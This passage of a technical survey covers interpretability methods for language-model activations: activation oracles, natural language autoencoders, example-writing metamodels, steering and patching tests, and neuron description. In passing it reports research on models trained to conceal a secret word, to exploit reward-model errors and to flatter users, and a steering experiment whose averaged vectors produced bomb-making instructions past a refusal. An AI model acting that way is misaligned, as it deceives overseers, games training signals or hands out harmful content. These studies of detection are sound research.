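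One test used versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The secret word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any finetuned model. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task about hidden instructions in code, it scored 59% against 52%.

Other researchers have found the oracles hard to use. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, answers were often too vague to be false, and prompting for specifics produced made-up details, stated confidently. Many apparent successes had a simple explanation, text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and answers from it, as any language model could.

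*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes some of the poor scores to how researchers counted answers. On a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle that tended to say "No" was right 50% of the time, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance.

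Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly is an easy way to filter out invented answers. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Even the improved oracles still invent details frequently, and further training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe.

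### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle has to be trained on questions with known answers, and its user has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that removes both requirements. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of English in place of the latents. A verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation.

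Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads the description, and applies a learned affine map to its activation at the last token. Training goes as follows:

1. Cut passages of text short at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be thinking about at each cut.
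2. Train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The pair then typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
3. Take new activations and sample several descriptions of each from the verbaliser.
4. Give each description the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's output.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the better-rewarded descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised start. At the same time, train the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

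Repeating steps 3 to 5 raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that the original h and the reconstruction ĥ both have length 1 in the released version. The squared error is then 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ), so the reward depends only on the cosine between them. For example, a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2.

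This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the supervised start, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. In runs with the supervised start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden code in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, though the writing got worse as training went on.

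The method has been most useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The main drawback is speed, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

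### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the activation at the line break.

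When the edit was strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained on a more suitable layer.

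The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name a number. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. The behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

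Both experiments show that the reconstructor has learned how the model represents a mouse or a penalty. They are weaker evidence about the verbaliser, because they support only the edited words in its description, and the rest could still be false.

### True and invented claims

Many of the other claims are false. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the original text. About 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

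True claims recurred at neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims. They could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about what the model is thinking is unknown.

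A later robustness study looked at how far the result depends on Claude's original descriptions. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after telling Claude to make its descriptions false. They compared them with autoencoders that had an ordinary start:

| | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
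| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left nearly all the claims false. It also made the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions less accurate. One likely reason false descriptions still allowed good reconstruction is that Claude's usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction.

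Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within 100 of about 780 training steps. The study used one small model and relatively little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, yet it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how truthful the descriptions are.

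### The model's state or the describer's guess

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the objective. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. If the verbaliser always wrote "Japan" for texts about Korea and "Korea" for texts about Japan, the reconstructor could learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

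A separately trained reconstructor would test descriptions more fairly, because it would not have learned patterns peculiar to the verbaliser. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes co-trained from independent reconstructors, and scores each claim separately instead of the whole description.

Any describer that is itself a language model may add nothing to what a model could work out from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no training for the task, and a describer trained on questions and answers. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, the trained describer averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model also averaged 0.64 when given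 only the text and no activations. Success on such questions is therefore no evidence that a describer has extracted any information beyond what is in the text.

Li and colleagues then finetuned the target model on invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, none of which were in the describers' training data. Both describers scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the describer was trained on the invented people. The trained describer still gave the expected answers 12 to 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained them.

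The zero scores may partly reflect how little information the activations contained, since a linear probe reached only 18 to 38% on an easier version of the task. The reverse experiment is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a describer can present its own knowledge as the target's.

The best contrary evidence is the secret-word test, because the oracle could not have found the word in the prompt or in its own training. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that only the finetuned target model had learned. These oracles were trained on more varied data than the describer Li and colleagues tested, which may explain the different results.

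Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. That model's knowledge of these errors came partly from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. The researchers acknowledge that the verbaliser had already learned about the study, because it started as a copy of the same model. It might therefore have supplied the name itself, which makes the result less conclusive.

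Describers can therefore recover information that is missing from the text, but a fluent, plausible answer is not evidence that they have. An answer is most credible when the describer could not have got it from any other source.

### Texts that a forward pass can check

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training a model to write examples instead of descriptions. Their maximally activating example metamodel, or MAEM (November 2026), receives a direction v and writes a text x that should excite it. The score is

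s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) is the activation of the model under study at token t. If the cosines at a text's four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, for example, its score is 0.8.

The MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, here Qwen3.6-27B, and is trained in two stages without anyone having to label a direction. Supervised training pairs activations with the text before them, and SAE directions with their top corpus examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards new texts according to their score over the last 16 tokens.

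This reward resembles that of a natural language autoencoder, which also depends on a cosine. For the second vector, the autoencoder uses a learned reconstructor's guess at the activation, while the MAEM uses the activation that its text produces. Anyone can therefore check a MAEM's output by running the model on the text and measuring the cosine. A high cosine proves that the text excites the direction, but a reader may still misidentify what in the text is responsible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also note that the MAEM might still learn to write degenerate text that scores well.

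On activations from new passages, a single MAEM text reached an average centred cosine of 0.80 and the best of 64 reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for corpus search. The MAEM texts were about as fluent as the original passages.

To test whether the texts reveal a direction's meaning, De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed differences of means for 334 AxBench concepts, from 48 texts with each concept and 48 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol then saw eight outputs from one method (or, for the Jacobian lens, a summary of the top ten tokens) and chose the concept from ten candidates. The researchers repeated the test on 119 steering vectors for personality traits and opinions, which they had trained by a different method.

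| Method | 334 concepts | 95% interval | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 93.4–97.9 | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 90.1–95.5 | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 81.4–88.9 | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 56.0–66.5 | 51.3% |

The MAEM and the autoencoder scored too closely to rank, and both did significantly better than the other two methods. The MAEM's texts were much shorter, averaging 49 tokens against 194, and one was enough to identify the concept 93.7% of the time. Corpus search might do better with more than 10 million tokens. Choosing from ten candidates is much easier than naming a concept unaided, so these scores overstate how well the methods would work on an unknown direction.

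The autoencoder did better at identifying intermediate steps that the model had not written out. On 92 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider in the question about legs, its descriptions named the step in 81.5% of cases. The MAEM's texts named it in 50.0%, and the Jacobian lens did so in 20.7% at one layer or 41.3% across eight layers.

The MAEM also fails on some latents. Of 512 SAE latents that it had not trained on, about 11% stayed inactive after eight texts, and 6.5% after all 64 attempts. Most failures were on rare latents or on latents that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a latent is active. If so, other describers should fail on the same latents.

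MAEM texts are also less varied than corpus examples, because the reward favours the single best match. This makes them worse for writing labels. When a language model wrote labels from MAEM texts, the labels were accurate but too narrow. They covered only 38% of the new passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus text. Labels based on a more diverse set of MAEM texts still covered fewer passages than those based on corpus text. All these results come from one model, and mainly from one layer.

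### A reading routine

A direction's negative can matter as much as the direction itself. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small weight changes that read one direction, a, and write another, b, so that a trigger such as "Norway" makes the model produce an unrelated set of words. The change adds (a·h)b to the stream. Reversing both vectors leaves this product the same, so the sign of a is arbitrary. With the better sign, 69% of the MAEM's texts named the trigger's topic. With both signs pooled, 35% did, so the wrong sign almost never worked. Singular vectors and principal components have arbitrary signs for the same reason.

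The following routine uses the logit lens and corpus search, which go wrong for different reasons. The logit lens depends on the output weights, and corpus search depends on the available texts. An oracle and an autoencoder would be a worse pair because both may draw on the same background knowledge.

1. Note the layer, and whether the vector is one that reads a feature or one that carries it.
2. Compute the promoted tokens and keep both ends of the list. The lowest tokens for v are the highest for −v. For a direction from an early or middle layer, use the Jacobian lens or the tuned lens.
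3. Search a corpus for v and for −v separately, after subtracting the mean activation. If −v gives a clear opposite, as with positive and negative sentiment, name the whole axis. If it gives nothing coherent, v may mark the presence of a single property. For an SAE latent, only the positive side shows when it is active.
4. Write a description before consulting a describer. If the two readings differ, record both, for example as "active in open brackets, promotes closing brackets".
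5. If they are still unclear, ask an oracle or autoencoder several times, without suggesting an answer, and keep only the claims that recur. Where the vector came from a particular text, give an ordinary language model the text alone. If it gives the same answer, the describer has added no evidence about the activation.
6. Write new texts that fit the description, along with near misses that share words or style but lack the property. Run the model on both sets and compare their dot products with v. If the near misses score as high as the matching texts, revise the description and test it again on fresh examples.

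## Testing whether the model uses a direction

A direction can fit its description on every text and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose an earlier layer writes a review's sentiment to two coordinates of the residual stream, and every later layer reads only the second. A probe on the first coordinate would classify the reviews perfectly, but changing that coordinate would not affect the output. Galeone and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE latent was active on 88% of questions about invented things and on none about real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and check whether the output changes.

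### Four interventions

For a unit vector v, the component of an activation h along v is h·v. The example below uses h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0).

| Intervention | New activation | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | Necessity |
| Mean ablation | h + (m − h·v)v | (2, 4) | Necessity |
| Steering | h + αv | (8, 4) | Sufficiency |
| Patching | h + (h′·v − h·v)v | (−1, 4) | Sufficiency |

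Here m is the average component over a dataset (2 in the example), α is the steering strength (5), and h′ is the activation from a run on another prompt, whose component is −1.

Removal and mean ablation test whether the model depends on the component. Mean ablation is safer when zero is an unusual value for h·v. If h·v normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the lost information. If neither intervention does any harm, the model may still use the direction but also hold the same information elsewhere. Later layers can also write the component back, so researchers often remove it at every layer.

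Steering and patching test whether changing only the activation's component along the direction is enough to change the output. Steering can push the component to values it never takes on ordinary text. Patching uses a value the model produced on another prompt, usually one that differs from the original only in the concept. But the rest of the activation still comes from the original prompt, so the combination may be one the model never produces.

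### Controls

The basic control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. Galeone and colleagues did this for a direction that controls whether Gemma wraps JSON in a Markdown code fence, which it always did without intervention. Adding the direction, which they computed from the output matrix, removed the fence on every query. None of 100 random directions did, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs.

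Random directions are a weaker control for removal. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/2,560 of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it changes very little. A fairer control is a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along v, such as one for an unrelated concept.

Varying α gives a dose-response curve. In the formatting test, the fence always appeared below α = 2.5 and never above 3.5, where the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. If an effect appears only when the added vector is as long as the activation, it is more likely to come from general disruption.

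A larger α also changes behavior other than the target, so comparing two directions at the same α can be unfair. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compare directions at strengths that have the same side effect on neutral text, measured as the average KL(normal predictions ‖ steered predictions) over 200 Wikipedia sentences.

One experiment steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when resampled, steering turned an additional 44% into "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect added 7%, 9% and 1%, respectively. Almost a third of the apparent effect in Qwen therefore did not require a specific direction.

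Neutral sentences can't reveal every kind of damage, so a full test also includes unrelated tasks, fluency ratings like those in AxBench, and cases where the behaviour should stay the same. For the "unknown" direction, those cases were questions that the models had answered correctly, and steering made the models abstain on 7, 3 and 1% more of them. All these measurements need texts that weren't used to fit the direction or to choose α and the layer.

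### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues applied most of these tests to the sentiment directions they had fitted to a film-review template. In Pythia-1.4B, they patched each direction's component between positive and negative prompts and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. They used new prompts from the template and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews:

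| Direction | Template | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Every fitted direction did far better than the random one, so the model responds to changes along them. But on real reviews, patching four of the five directions flipped at most about one prediction in six. Alignment search has an advantage in this test because it trains the direction to change predictions when patched. Each method's figures come from the layer where it worked best.

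The removal test used reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the alignment-search direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62% and reduced the gap between the logits for the right and wrong answers by 71%. Removing random directions changed both figures by less than 1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model depends on the direction for most of its accuracy above chance (38 of 50 points).

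Removing the direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points, so nearly everything the commas contributed seems to lie along this one direction.

Tigges and colleagues also steered the model by subtracting multiples of the direction. As the multiples grew, its continuations of an enthusiastic review became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. They were wary of pushing activations outside the normal range, and trusted the result partly because it agreed with the patching.

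### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching can succeed even with a direction that the model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output ignores h₁. It depends on h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so in practice h₃ does all the work. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in components from a run on x = 5:

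| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction mixes h₁, which doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which is normally inactive. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs. But the patch writes half of that difference to h₂, which changes the output, so the patch looks exactly as successful as patching h₃.

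MLP layers have many dimensions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the stream and are what Makelov and colleagues call disconnected.

They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used alignment search to find directions for the order of the two names, and patched between prompts with opposite orders. One direction was in the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The first column of results shows how much of the model's preference for the right name the patch removed, so values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average:

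| What they patched | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. For the stream, "connected" means readable by the three attention heads that contribute most to the model's performance on this task. An effective MLP direction could still be found after that layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

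They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL when they patched MLP directions to change the facts it gave, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. A popular method of editing facts makes a small change to an MLP's output matrix, and they showed that in layers 20 to 35 this is nearly equivalent to patching a direction. So a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

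### The reply

In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". Their paper, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argues that the patches reveal real facts about distributed representations. A layer's activations naturally vary along some directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a faithful direction may also include a disconnected part.

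Their main example is the three-unit network. The direction of h₃, which everyone accepts as genuine, splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. The patching formula needs a unit vector, and if we rescale the connected part to length 1, the output is 5. But this network has only one output, so the connected part of the mixed direction lies along the same line, and the mixed direction also passes the rescaled test. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge how good the test is. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions in this network is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's axes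 can exchange the two.

The reply's objections to the experiments are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failed search, not a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often perform the same task, so one that removes almost half the preference matters. In their experiments on facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model give the other prompt's answer.

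Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same figures. Intervening in the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions, while intervening in the MLP flipped 4%. Both groups therefore find the name order in the residual stream and hardly any of it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through it. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

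### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

A different problem in the residual stream is that many unrelated vectors can produce the same behaviour. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from a vector of length 7, found by the search for large effects described earlier, that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. The post then trains a new vector to cause the same average activation at layer 16, removing any overlap with the original vector and all previous ones after each training step. Repeating this gave 1,558 vectors in a stream of 2,048 dimensions before their lengths began to fall to zero. Most of those up to the 800s made the model write code, including on other kinds of prompts.

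The author ran three checks:

- On a question about building a bomb, the steered predictions stayed very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th vector.
- The new vectors were much longer than the original. When the author shortened some of them to length 7, the model refused to answer, as it normally would.
- Averages mostly failed. The average of the first two vectors sometimes produced code, the average of three produced bomb-making instructions in plain prose, and the average of 20 produced a refusal.

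The post doesn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same greater length.

Small overlaps with one real "code" direction could explain part of this, but many of the vectors seem to reach the same result through different nonlinear effects. Suppose adding 2 units along the code direction is enough to make the model write code. As many as 800 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.035 with that direction, so each would work at a length of about 57 and fail at a length of 7. The average of 20 such vectors at the working length would still add 2 units along the code direction, with smaller components in other directions, so it should work at least as well as the individual vectors, but it worked less well.

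The author offers two explanations but is not confident in either. The model may have several directions for a common concept such as code, or the vectors may be unnatural inputs that happen to trigger the behaviour. One could test this by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether its activations extend along these vectors. Until someone does that, successful steering with one of these vectors is no reason to call it *the* direction for code.

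Ordinary steering vectors aren't unique either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means vectors from the same examples in seven prompt formats. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### Reliability across inputs

Steering can work on average and still fail on many questions. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions. With every prompt format, steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

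Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups separated clearly along the difference of means. This makes sense because the average of differences that point in many directions represents few of them well. Researchers can check both properties before steering, but the evidence that they matter comes from one older model and one question format.

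*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes similar failures in a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues. These occurred partly because models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data was balanced. Steering also had weaker effects when the test prompts contained instructions for or against the behaviour.

The strength needed also varies from case to case. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose the strength α separately for each case so that a probe's output would be close to 0 or 1. On one dataset of facts, the median strength needed to push activations away from the concept was 10.5, but a tenth of cases needed at least 66.5. A single α would therefore be too weak for some inputs or far too strong for others. These are the strengths needed to change the probe's output, and changing the model's behaviour may require different ones.

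Detection scores don't predict how well steering works. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), directions from two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 75% of the time with one and 58.3% with the other. In another model, Dolphin, steering towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, but steering away from it made the output break down.

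### Why the best detector may steer badly

Sadeghi and Becker also measured how the best direction changes between the two tasks. Their directions have the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), scaled to length 1.

This is again the covariance-corrected direction, which approaches the difference of means as λ grows. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

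Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, steering with the best detection direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means, at the same level of side effects. In a sweep over layers, the best range of λ for steering was the same as the range for detection or higher, closer to the difference of means, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

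This supports the earlier explanation that subtracting ordinary variation improves a detector, while steering works better when it moves activations the way the concept does. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means, but that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when fitting and steering used matched texts.

Some larger gaps arise simply because the directions were computed from different data. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between directions that detect a value and directions that steer towards it. The detectors separated texts that involve the value from texts that don't, while the steering directions came from the model's activations as it wrote text emphasising the value. The two sets would probably differ even if both used the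 same formula.

The angle between two directions can't replace an intervention. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine of 0.12 between a direction that detects invented things and one for refusal, and values up to 0.20 in other models. They also found that the cosine didn't predict which behaviours researchers can steer, because it was about as low for behaviours they could steer well. Even for the code fence, where one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour, a direction fitted to the activations was nearly orthogonal to that direction.

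## Sampling a neuron's whole activation range and scoring a description

The model's weights already fix what a neuron reads, so researchers don't need to search for the neuron, only to describe the text that activates it. They usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts share. This often gives a clear description, but one that covers only a small part of the neuron's behaviour. A good description also has to account for the weaker activations and for the texts that leave the neuron inactive. The usual test is whether someone who has only the description can predict the neuron's activations on new text.

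### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a neuron behaves as follows over a million tokens. The last column is the correlation between its activation and a prediction of 1 for that type of token and 0 for every other token.

| Type of token | Tokens | Activation | Share of total activation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 6 | 11% | 0.65 |
| B | 50,000 | 1 | 89% | 0.75 |
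| Everything else | 949,000 | 0 | 0% | – |

The 20 strongest examples are all type A, and so are the 1,000 strongest. Reading more of them would only make someone more confident that the neuron detects A, even though B alone predicts its activations better than A does. Many neurons in the toy network that computed absolute values behaved this way.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a neuron's most strongly activating images matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating images each matter several times more than an average image, but there are too few of them to account for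 much of the total. One neuron activated strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. The percentages may differ in language models, where many neurons are inactive on most tokens.

### One neuron in several corpora

A neuron's strongest examples also depend on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

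Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a neuron's top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four corpora, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to two causes. The four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from corpus to corpus. Nearby sentences in that space also tend to be similar, so the top ten can share a topic even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, about as often as for neurons.

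That last result is less surprising because the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector at the special token that opens each sentence, not hidden units of an MLP. There is little reason to expect such coordinates to mean more than random directions do. MLP neurons might have more consistent meanings, but their top examples still depend on the corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top examples by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by activation and counting how often common tokens occurred in each group. In any one corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23 to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. So there were some consistent meanings, but the top ten sentences were a poor guide to them.

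### How to sample the whole range

The following procedure shows more of a neuron's behaviour than a list of top examples:

1. **Record.** Run the model on text from several sources and save the neuron's activation at every token. Set some texts aside for scoring.
2. **Plot a histogram.** Use a logarithmic scale for the counts, or the rare high values will be invisible. Note how often the neuron is inactive and whether the active values form separate peaks.
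3. **Sample from quantile bins.** Sort the active tokens by value, divide them into bins of equal size and draw the same number from each. Show each token with the text before it.
4. **Add random texts.** Most will leave the neuron inactive, and a description has to predict that too.
5. **Add near misses.** These come in once there is a draft description to test. For a neuron that seems to respond to "stop" after "don't", try "stop" after "won't" and "don't" before other verbs.
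6. **Check negative values.** A ReLU neuron has none. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, can go down to about −0.17. In a gated MLP, negative activations can be as large as positive ones, and the neuron then adds the reverse of its output vector to the stream. Such a neuron needs bins on both sides of zero.

Sampling from quantile bins can miss rare strong activations. The example neuron has 51,000 active tokens, so with ten bins the top bin holds 5,100 tokens, of which only 1,000 are type A. Ten random draws from that bin have an 11% chance of including no type A tokens. Keeping the list of top examples helps, as does adding bins of equal width, which would separate the values near 6 from those near 1.

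*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of this for SAE latents. It bins documents by their highest activation, adds a bin of inactive documents, and gives a language model ten snippets from across the bins. The model writes a description of at most 20 words, then has to place 50 other documents in the right bins.

Many methods still sample only the top of the activation range. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a common method that draws 15 texts at random from a latent's top 1,000 activations. For the example neuron, all 15 would be type A.

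### Scoring by simulation

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the description and its test. They applied their method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the neuron's five top excerpts of 64 tokens. Change negative activations to 0 and convert the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
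2. Have GPT-4 write a short description from these excerpts and numbers.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and have it predict the activation at each token of other excerpts. This is the simulation.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

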